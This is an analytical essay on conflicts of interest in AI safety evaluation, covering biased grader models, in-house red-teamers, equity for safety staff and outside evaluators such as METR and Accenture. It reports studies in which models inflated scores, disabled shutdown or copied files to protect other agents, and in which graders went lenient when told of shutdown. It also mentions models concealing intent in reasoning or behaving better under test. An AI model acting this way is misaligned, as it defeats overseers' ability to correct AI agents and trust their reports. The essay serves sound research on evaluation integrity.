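A plausible cause is that a grader with no answer key will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. This differs from a preference for familiar style, and an answer key should remove most of the effect. The study can't confirm the cause, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a grader without changing its ability. Agreement on exam questions may also be a poor guide to whether two models would judge a simulated act of sabotage the same way.

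The measure works for closed models and needs no disclosure from their makers, but it has no obvious cut-off either. A sensible rule would probably use both kinds of test. It would automatically exclude any grader that shares a developer or a base model with the candidate, and any grader for which either model's maker acknowledges training on the other's outputs. For any remaining pair, the developer would compare the grader's verdicts with those of other graders on a sample of the actual task. The developer test would exclude some graders with little measurable bias, such as a distant older model, but it is still worth keeping because the company has a stake in the score even when the models have little in common.

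### Likeness without an interest

Preference leakage can occur even when a judge model can't identify whose answer it is grading. When Li and colleagues prompted judges to identify answers from the judges' own student models, they did about as well as guessing, or worse. A small text classifier, however, identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' answers carried recognisable marks of their teachers, and the judges apparently favoured those marks without identifying their source.

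This bias doesn't involve a stake in the verdict. To test for something closer to a stake, researchers have to keep the text the same and change what depends on the verdict. Gupta and colleagues did this with 1,520 responses, which three graders labelled safe or unsafe. They told the graders in some runs that low scores would cause the model to be retrained or permanently shut down, and in others that high scores would cause it to be deployed to millions of users.

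The graders generally became more lenient. In the most extreme case, R1-Distill's rate of "unsafe" verdicts on subtly harmful responses fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. But averaging the published results across graders, conditions and types of response gives a fall of only 2.7 percentage points on one safety benchmark and 0.5 on the other.

Gupta and colleagues had expected the prospect of deployment to make graders stricter, and they suggest that any mention of consequences triggers a habit of avoiding conflict. But a grader that favoured the model would also be lenient when a high score led to the model's deployment, so the results fit both explanations. The experiment also didn't test whether adding a harmless sentence would change the verdicts, and it might have. Favouritism towards the grader's own family looks unlikely, because most of the responses came from other families and Qwen2.5-72B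 was not unusually lenient towards its own responses.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) describes other experiments, in which eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, had a chance to protect another AI agent. In one scenario, a model scored 20 answers by the agent. The model had information that the company would shut the agent down if its average score fell below a threshold, and the answers were bad enough to fail. The model could also read a record of its past dealings with the agent, including a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

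All eight models sometimes protected the other agent by inflating scores, disabling the shutdown or copying the agent's files to another server. They did so more often when the agent had a good record, in up to 99% of runs for some behaviours. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed out in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting a peer. But a model might reasonably take a detailed trust record as a hint that the relationship was supposed to matter.

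In the default design of *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, the two agents shared a family name, such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2. That design can't separate loyalty to a family from a general reluctance to see a colleague shut down. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, reproduced the main pattern in five models. In four models, it then replaced the AI agent with a human employee who would lose their job over a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI. With about 50 runs in each condition, the replication could easily have missed a difference of 15 percentage points, but the result is evidence against any strong loyalty to other AIs.

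Conflicting instructions are another possible explanation, raised in an older dispute, but they fit score inflation less well than they fit resistance to shutdown. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traced Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts to avoid its own shutdown to such a conflict, because the model had to finish a set of maths problems and also allow an interruption. An instruction to score answers accurately doesn't conflict with shutting down an agent that fails.

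For a recusal rule, a grader's motive matters less than what triggers the behaviour. If graders protect any colleague with a good record, excluding graders from the same family won't help, because those from another family will do the same. It would probably help to keep the trust record and the threshold out of the grader's instructions.

### A lean that every grader shares

Recusal works by replacing one evaluator with another who has a different bias or none. Goel and colleagues saw signs that such replacements are getting harder to find. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

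A panel is less useful when its graders' errors overlap. If the errors of n graders have the same variance and every pair has correlation r, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent graders would. With a correlation of 0.5, five graders are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more graders can't raise that number above two.

A bias that all graders share equally is worse, because comparing graders can't reveal it. If the four graders that Awuni and colleagues used had all overrated Qwen's answers by five points, those points would cancel out in the column-wise score, and the analysis would count them as part of the answers' quality.

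*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared several graders with human labels on essays by learners of English. When the graders were wrong, they were almost always too harsh, with between 96.9% and 99.5% of each grader's errors falling below the human label. Swapping one of these graders for another would have changed little. Uniform harshness may not change a ranking, but it matters when an essay or an AI system has to reach a fixed pass mark.

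When every judge has the same conflict, courts rely on the rule of necessity, but AI developers can use an evaluator that isn't a language model. A program can run the code a model wrote, an answer key can settle a factual question, and people can label a sample of the rest. The human labels also show how biased the model graders are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) puts the cost of measuring and monitoring a grader's severity at a few hundred dollars, and recommends repeating the check because providers change their models without notice.

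## Red-teamers employed by the company whose model they test

A developer can measure a grader model's bias by rerunning it under different conditions, but no study has directly measured the bias of staff red-teamers. The best evidence comes from a few occasions when insiders and outsiders judged the same material.

Staff red-teamers write prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, hide instructions in files it will read, and set up situations in which it could cheat or commit sabotage. They also decide when to give up on an idea, and few of these decisions leave a record that others can check.

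A red-teamer can favour the company by giving up early, without writing anything false. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each day of testing has a 10% chance of exposing it. Someone who tests for 20 days will miss the flaw about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and someone who gives up after 10 days will miss it about 35% of the time. In either case, a tester who misses the flaw can honestly report finding nothing.

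### What a damaging finding can cost

A finding that delays a launch may reduce the value of the red-teamer's shares and perhaps their bonus. It also disappoints colleagues who have worked on the model for months and may influence the red-teamer's next promotion. Red-teamers who helped design the safeguards have another reason to hope their attacks fail, much as Chief Justice Castille had reason to resist findings against his old office.

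Red-teamers also have motives to be candid. They earn their reputation by finding flaws, and it is embarrassing when an outsider quickly finds one they missed. The company also has legal reasons to hear bad news. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a public share sale that it "may imminently meet" one of its own risk thresholds. American law makes companies liable for material misstatements in such filings, so playing down a danger can be expensive.

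Some employees also fear what they are building. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) quotes Mills as writing that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Those who own shares hold this view against their financial interest, so a stake evidently doesn't stop people from reaching alarming conclusions. But worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, and telling a reporter about a fear is different from signing an assessment that delays a launch.

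### Whether safety staff should own shares

Shares are a large part of pay at AI companies. Safety researchers, including some at Anthropic, have argued publicly about whether people who assess risk should accept them. Opponents argue that a safety evaluator can influence whether the company delays a model or, in an extreme case, stops building stronger ones. Either decision could cost shareholders, including the evaluator, a great deal of money. People tend to favour their own financial interests, often without noticing. The company could avoid this conflict by paying safety evaluators the same amount in cash, and the evaluators could sell the shares they already own.

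One Anthropic employee replied that they had hardly ever thought about their shares when arguing internally for measures that would cost the company money. Critics objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Experiments by Moore and colleagues support the critics, because the agents greatly underestimated how much their role had swayed them.

A better reply is that friends, colleagues and a prestigious job distort judgement much more than shares do. This may well be right, since agents on a flat fee also leaned towards their own side. If so, cash pay would leave much of the bias in place, but that isn't a reason to keep the shares as well.

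Many employees intend to give their shares to charity. A pledge removes most of the personal gain, but the donor still wants the gift to be large. Selling the shares doesn't fully solve this, because an evaluator who owns no shares may know that colleagues have pledged far larger sums to the same causes, and may want the company to prosper for that reason.

The argument seems to me to depend on the premise of equal cash pay. If the company won't offer it, an evaluator who refuses shares takes a large pay cut, and people who care about both safety and money will have a reason to work on making models more capable instead. Shares usually vest (become the employee's own) over several years, so an evaluator who plans to sell them has a stake until then.

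Owning equity in the company may even help an evaluator persuade colleagues, who can see that the evaluator will lose money along with them. But outsiders are more likely to trust someone with nothing to lose. For the few employees who sign a risk assessment, outsiders' trust matters more, and replacing their equity with equal pay in cash is a modest price for it. The company should bear that cost, since it created the conflict.

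### A second team inside the company

Another possible safeguard is to have one group of employees check another's work. Anthropic tried this with a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from Claude Opus 4 at very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, an outside research organisation, each reviewed the report. Both accepted its estimate of the risk but criticised parts of its argument.

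Bowman (2025) writes in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the internal team had all the information the report's writers had, checked their facts and reanalysed many of the results. The team disagreed with some of the framing. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and could question staff in many parts of the company.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look innocent. A model under that pressure may learn to leave out its bad intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that its answer might be wrong, and revised parts of its risk report.

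A misunderstanding between teams at Anthropic caused the mistake, and there is no sign that anyone wanted to hide the problem. Employees can easily accept a colleague's assurance where an outsider would have to ask for the evidence. An internal reviewer paid entirely in cash might have made the same assumption.

METR also thought that Anthropic had been too quick to dismiss the possibility that the model recognised tests and behaved better in them. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, including some new ones. The total fell partly because Anthropic had improved its report. METR could do little to check the company's answers independently. It had asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

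### Sixteen employees and one question

Anthropic relied on its staff's judgement more directly in its February 2026 risk report. In one section, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

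Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It concluded that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

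METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identified other features of the survey that could have made the model look less capable. The form included a statement that employees' answers would help to rule the higher risk level in or out, and the table with the key question covered abilities "we don't expect to see". The most reassuring answer employees could give was a probability below 50%, so even if they had all chosen it, the result would have been compatible with a 40% chance.

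METR had only summaries of the follow-up conversations and no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But following up only on the worrying answers would skew the count even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose four employees misread the question, and two give a worrying answer by mistake while the other two give a reassuring one. The follow-up will correct only the worrying answers. To avoid this, Anthropic could have followed up with all 16, or with a random sample.

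METR accepted that the risk was very low but didn't think the report's evidence established this. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible account of the model automating a dangerous field. Anthropic was probably right about the model, but its employees' answers couldn't establish that. METR had seen non-public material, including an internal review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it made no redactions.

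### Just under two or about two

By August 2026 the answer was much closer to a threshold. Anthropic's policy has an early warning level for AI research that speeds itself up. As Cotra describes it, the company reaches that level when its models improve twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic rated the risk from automated R&D as low and said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

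According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report's private version was less definite than the public one. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

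METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, judged from the published evidence that Anthropic had crossed it by November, when she wrote.

METR had far more access than in February. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received training data and test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. It did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote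 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

According to the available accounts, the insiders' private view was close to the outsiders' view. Anthropic's private writing differed more from what it told the public. Replacing the employees who did the analysis might therefore have changed little, because whoever condensed it into a sentence for publication left out the doubt. That sentence wasn't false, since it matched the company's central estimate, but it put the company on the side of its own threshold that suited it.

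Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had much less to work with when it reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic again had a veto that it didn't use.

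The 2025 pilot and the two reviews of automated R&D all involve the same developer, Anthropic, and the same outside reviewer, METR, which needed Anthropic's cooperation. In all three, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. This is mildly reassuring about Anthropic's staff, but a lenient evaluator and a strict one will both pass a model that is well within the limit. Only the August case was close enough to a threshold for a slight bias to change the conclusion.

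### When rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. This reverses the usual stake, because a tester gains if a competitor's model looks bad. Yet Anthropic's testers judged that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own. They had more concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

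Praise for a competitor is more credible than praise for one's own product, but each company knew the other was about to publish a verdict on its models, which gave both a reason to be polite. The companies also used different tests, so nobody can compare their verdicts directly to see whether either favored its own models.

A joint exercise could measure this if both teams attacked both models for the same number of hours. Suppose Anthropic's team found 6 serious failures in Claude and OpenAI's found 9, while OpenAI's team found 7 in a GPT model and Anthropic's found 10. Each team would have found three fewer failures in its own company's model than its rival did. Like the column-wise comparison that Awuni and colleagues made with grader models, this one does not depend on which model is safer. It would still not separate leniency towards one's own model from zeal against a competitor's,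 so the exercise would need a third team with no tie to either company. Familiarity with their own model could also help insiders find more failures in it, which would hide some of their leniency.

### Searching without certifying

Excluding staff from red-teaming altogether would discard what they know about the model. A narrower rule would let them search for failures but not certify that there are none. When an employee finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, someone else can repeat the attack, and it works or fails regardless of whether the employee owns shares. When an employee reports finding nothing, the value of that report depends on how well they searched, and outsiders can't easily repeat the search.

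In the earlier example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has the serious flaw. If a red-teamer searches for 20 days and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 3%. If the red-teamer gives up after 10 days, it falls only to about 8%. The clean report is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which figure applies.

Under this rule, Anthropic could have used the 2025 internal team's criticisms but not its endorsement. Five worrying answers out of 16 in the February survey would have been a good reason to investigate, but the company could not have used the survey to rule out the danger. In August, someone outside the company would have decided whether the evidence supported "not yet".

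The recusal rule has to cover severity ratings and repairs as well as final approval, because an employee who rates a failure as minor or declares it fixed has partly certified the model. Staff could propose a rating or a repair, but someone else would have to confirm it. Even well-meaning staff can overlook a broken safeguard for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

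Keeping the certifier independent of the search is harder. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) argues that companies have a conflict of interest when they design, run or interpret tests of their own models, and that these tasks can be hard to separate. If staff choose all the tests, an outsider who reviews the results may certify a model without learning what the staff didn't test for. The certifier should therefore be able to add tests and see the failed attacks, including the hours spent on them, as well as the successful ones.

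A certifier could also plant flaws to measure how well the staff search. Anthropic tested its own audits in a similar way: it trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company, then checked whether the audits would expose them. Suppose an outsider planted 20 flaws without telling the red-teamers what they were. A clean report would be much more credible from a team that found 18 of them than from one that found 8. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the result would probably overstate the team's skill. It would still show whether the team searched seriously, and repeating the test with some teams paid in shares and others in cash would begin to measure the effect of the stake.

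No company could call in an outsider for every internal decision, so the rule should specify which decisions require one. These should include public release and wide use inside the company, since waiting for release would be too late for a model that staff already use to build its successor. Internal use is especially important to cover if developers respond to their employees' fears by keeping their strongest models to themselves. Someone other than management should also be able to start the process. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, can already request an outside review of the risk report, but Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August edition.

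## Outside evaluators who depend on the company they assess

If a developer's staff may not certify their own model, someone outside the company has to. But outsiders can rarely examine an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation, and many also need its funding. Their freedom to give an unwelcome verdict depends on whether the developer could later withdraw that access or funding.

### Four kinds of dependence

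Payment is the most familiar kind of dependence. A developer can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, and an evaluator that also sells the developer other services may lose that business too.

Access gives a developer a similar hold over evaluators it doesn't pay. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a developer invites an evaluator back after each assessment. The evaluator can expect nine more assessments on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If a harsh report lowers the chance of the next invitation to 60%, and later invitations are as likely as before, the average falls to six (0.6 × 10). That loss would matter to an evaluator whose research and reputation depend on seeing the newest models.

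Staff also move between evaluation organizations and developers. A former employee may still have friends at the company, own shares in it, or take pride in the work they did there. An evaluator who hopes to join the company may hesitate to embarrass a future manager.

Finally, an evaluator and a developer may share a funder, such as a donor who supports the evaluator and has invested in the developer. The evaluator then has an indirect reason to want the developer to do well. Shared funders can also give several evaluators the same bias, and adding more evaluators with the same funders wouldn't remove it.

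### The rules evaluators have written

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. The evaluators METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, and METR also contributed to the standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes and criticises its main clauses on conflicts of interest.

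Section 2.2 of AEF-1 requires that the company under assessment has not exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For lesser ties, Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts clearly. It must disclose any stake that a competitor of the assessed company holds in the evaluator (2.4(3)) and say whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the assessed company or a direct competitor (2.4(5)).

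Apollo Research, a safety lab, accepts payment from the companies it evaluates and generally asks for the market rate. It argues that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as they do in established industries, at least until better mechanisms exist. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists four limits:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
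- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses any individual with a financial interest in the organisation from that evaluation.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

The third rule is close to the one for federal judges, and as published, it sets no minimum amount. But it applies to individuals, and Apollo itself still wants the client to hire it again. Experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that a fee may influence the findings even when it doesn't vary with them.

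METR relies on donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, which let it run their models without paying.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's test for conflicts. Staff write down the full details of a person's potential conflict and contribution, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is much like the general standard for American judges and has the same weakness, because the organisation whose impartiality is in question applies the test to itself. The quoted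 wording covers only the staff who work on an assessment, not METR's donors.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) goes further than AEF-1. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company.

Evaluators must be independent. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or reward them for particular findings. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements. Evaluators should be open about their methods and terms, and should be able to reach the company's board directly. Companies may redact reports only for a limited time and for specified reasons, such as security or intellectual property. Evaluators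 need protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report. They should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

### Accenture, paid by Anthropic

On 18 September, the day the Forum published its letter, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and can observe models during training. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

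The arrangement fails the letter's condition on other business. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has more at stake than its evaluation fee. It helps other businesses adopt Claude, and a public finding that Claude was unsafe would make that harder. Paying Faculty's evaluators separately would help only a little, since Accenture, their parent company, would still have the same stake in the result, as the village did in the Monroeville case.

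Accenture depends less on Anthropic than these facts suggest. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal. Accenture could therefore sell a rival's models if it fell out with Anthropic. Ties to rival companies may partly offset each other, as they perhaps did among FDA advisers. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI in practice, which a small research group may lack.

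Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc writes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but will pay directly because neither exists yet. That is a reasonable justification for paying the evaluator, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose a major business partner when it could have paid a firm with which it had no other business.

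### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR took no payment for investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the investigation for just over 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

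The evaluators had a lot of discretion. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. They estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. Anthropic's warning threshold is close to 2, so an evaluator could have placed the company on either side of it without falsifying anything. METR published these alternatives, so readers can see how much the result depended on its choices.

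An evaluator with a conflict of interest might have leaned toward a high or a low figure, because it isn't clear which would have pleased Anthropic. A high figure suggests that the company has crossed its own threshold, but it could also impress investors just before a public share sale.

One of METR's evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this in its report and, as Bak-Coleman points out, still answered "No" to the AEF-1 question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, since the evaluator didn't yet work for Anthropic, but on its own it would have misled a reader. The National Institutes of Health would not have let a grant reviewer assess an application from an institution where the reviewer had recently interviewed for a job.

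METR's own test gives a less certain result. A reasonable reader would probably trust the report a little less, but whether the difference is "material" depends on what the evaluator did. In a team this small, one person can influence many of the choices that moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. A stricter rule would have required the evaluator to choose between the talks and the assessment, but disclosure in the final report came too late for that.

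The redactions are a bigger problem for readers because they removed most of METR's best evidence. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to take METR's word for what the redacted evidence showed.

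Under the Forum's letter, Anthropic would have needed a narrower right, limited in time and confined to specified interests. Its concern about helping other developers might still have qualified as protecting intellectual property or public safety. When METR (2026) earlier reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it assessed the redactions by their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they were material. Such a review is useful, but the reviewer needs the company's cooperation to see the redacted material.

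### Goodfire, between two rivals

In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. According to Bak-Coleman, the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Section 2.2 wouldn't bar the arrangement, because it covers control by the assessed company, not by a competitor.

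The Forum's letter is stricter, since it rules out evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs. But the signatories didn't say whether a minority stake counts as ownership. Medical bodies have dealt with this more directly, and the American cardiology societies, for example, treat a tie to the maker of a competing product as a conflict.

Anthropic's stake gives Goodfire a reason to be too hard on OpenAI, whereas most evaluators have a reason to be too lenient. This affects who can consent to the conflict. When a developer accepts a verdict from its own staff, it waives a protection meant for other people. Here OpenAI would suffer most from an unfair verdict, and it could have chosen another assessor, so its consent carries some weight. But OpenAI also controls Goodfire's access, which gives Goodfire a reason to be lenient, and nobody can assume the two pressures cancel out. A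 rival's stake in the assessor also raises a question about confidential information.

### What AEF-1 leaves out

Bak-Coleman lists five gaps in AEF-1. The most serious probably comes from the word "simultaneously", which excludes recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He gives two examples besides the METR job talks. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, and contributed to its published safety report on GPT-4o, later co-wrote Transluce's assessment of that model. Another left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that assessed OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist omits his recent employment. The journal *PNAS* requires authors to declare interests from the previous 48 months, which would probably cover both.

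The remaining gaps concern competitors, relatives and friends, future access, and donors. To show how they combine, Bak-Coleman imagines a founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father is also a potential investor in the company. During an assessment, the sister offers the founder a job at four times his salary, and he worries that he would lose the job and future access if he wrote a harsh report. No specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would reveal any of this. A conscientious evaluator would still have to report it under the general duty in section 2.4, but a checklist exists partly for evaluators who are less conscientious or don't notice their own conflicts.

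The Forum could easily close some of these gaps by replacing "simultaneously" with a fixed period and adding pending offers, siblings and parents. Future access is harder to address. Every evaluator who wants to do the work again has that interest, so disclosing it wouldn't help readers distinguish one evaluator from another.

Evaluators funded by donors can still have indirect ties to AI companies. Bak-Coleman describes a network in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, an organisation in this network, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if oil companies and their investors had the same ties to environmental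 inspectors.

The comparison explains why people might distrust the evaluators, but connections alone don't show that their verdicts are biased. A donor with shares in a developer may want accurate warnings, and a grant from a pooled fund gives each donor little control. METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees removes one possible source of influence, but as worded on its website, it doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, who may hold more shares than most current employees.

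### An accountant's test

In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), quoted in *Auditor independence*, the U.S. Supreme Court called an accountant who certifies a company's accounts a "public watchdog". The Court said the accountant owes ultimate allegiance to creditors, shareholders and the investing public, and must "maintain total independence from the client at all times".

METR would fail a literal reading of this test. It needed Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, used Anthropic's tokens and accepted its redactions, and one of its evaluators was discussing a job there. Most accountants would fail it too, since their clients choose and pay them. METR's funding makes it more independent than an accounting firm, but it has less independent access, because the law requires public companies to have an audit and no comparable law made Anthropic let METR in. METR has also said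 that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude did not amount to auditing, so applying the test means judging METR in a role it hadn't claimed.

American regulators don't rely only on a list of forbidden ties. In 2022 the acting chief accountant of the Securities and Exchange Commission warned that decisions about auditor independence "cannot be limited to a checklist", according to Freshfields' *SEC Remains Focused on Auditor Independence, Cautioning Against “Checklist Compliance” Mentality* (2022). The job talks at METR illustrate why, since the checklist answer was accurate but readers learned of the conflict only because METR disclosed it separately.

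### The evaluators' case

People involved in the Forum answered Bak-Coleman's first article by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticised in his second. The signatories of the Forum's letter had already conceded part of his argument. They wrote that their list was incomplete and that "far more work will be necessary", and they asked for protected funding and limits on retaliation. These measures would address the fear of losing access better than any disclosure form.

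METR can also point to its record. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February staff survey and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic still gave METR far more access three months after that review, and both METR and Cotra then publicly questioned whether the company remained below its own warning threshold.

This is evidence against the idea that evaluators who depend on access can't risk criticising the developer. But it comes from one developer, Anthropic, at a time when journalists and investors were watching and excluding METR would have looked bad. METR also agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low, so nobody knows how Anthropic would react to a report that a model was too dangerous to release.

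Evaluators that avoid one source of dependence may have to rely on another. Apollo's fees let it pay its staff without relying on donors who may own AI shares, while METR avoids the fees but needs such donors. A rule that excluded both fees and interested donors would leave evaluators with little funding unless a government or a new institution paid them. METR offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which makes a job at a developer less tempting, but few charities could also match the value of a developer's shares.

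### Changing who pays and who chooses

Pooled funding makes an evaluator less dependent on any one developer. If five developers each paid $40 million a year into a fund that paid the evaluators, a developer that withdrew in anger would cut the budget by a fifth instead of ending it. A compulsory levy would prevent developers from withdrawing at all. Public money would have a similar effect, although governments can have a stake too, for example when they buy the models or want their own country's companies to win.

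Tech Policy Press has published a plan, based on Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, to fund independent assessments of general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* objected that AI safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they choose. It proposed a body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence.

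Funding reform alone would leave Accenture's successor in METR's position, free of the company's money but still dependent on its permission. The developer would also still choose the evaluator. If a regulator or clearinghouse instead picked evaluators at random from a qualified list, a harsh report wouldn't change an evaluator's chance of returning, and its expected number of assessments wouldn't drop from nine to six. The assigned evaluator would need a legal right of entry, or the developer could still refuse it or delay it until after the launch.

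The repeat measurements that supported random assignment in Gujarat are hard to copy for AI, but a clearinghouse could send two evaluators to a sample of cases and compare their reports. The number of qualified evaluators also limits random assignment. A list of 12 organisations may include only three or four that can assess a specialised subject such as biological weapons, and fewer after the clearinghouse removes those with ties to the developer.

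Licensing would let a regulator set conflict rules and revoke the licenses of evaluators who break them. Evaluators would then have something to lose by being too lenient as well as by being too strict. But if developers could choose among licensed firms, they would still have reason to pick the most accommodating one. Certifying auditors did not prevent this in Gujarat. Licensing therefore works best for deciding which evaluators are eligible, with someone other than the developer assigning them.

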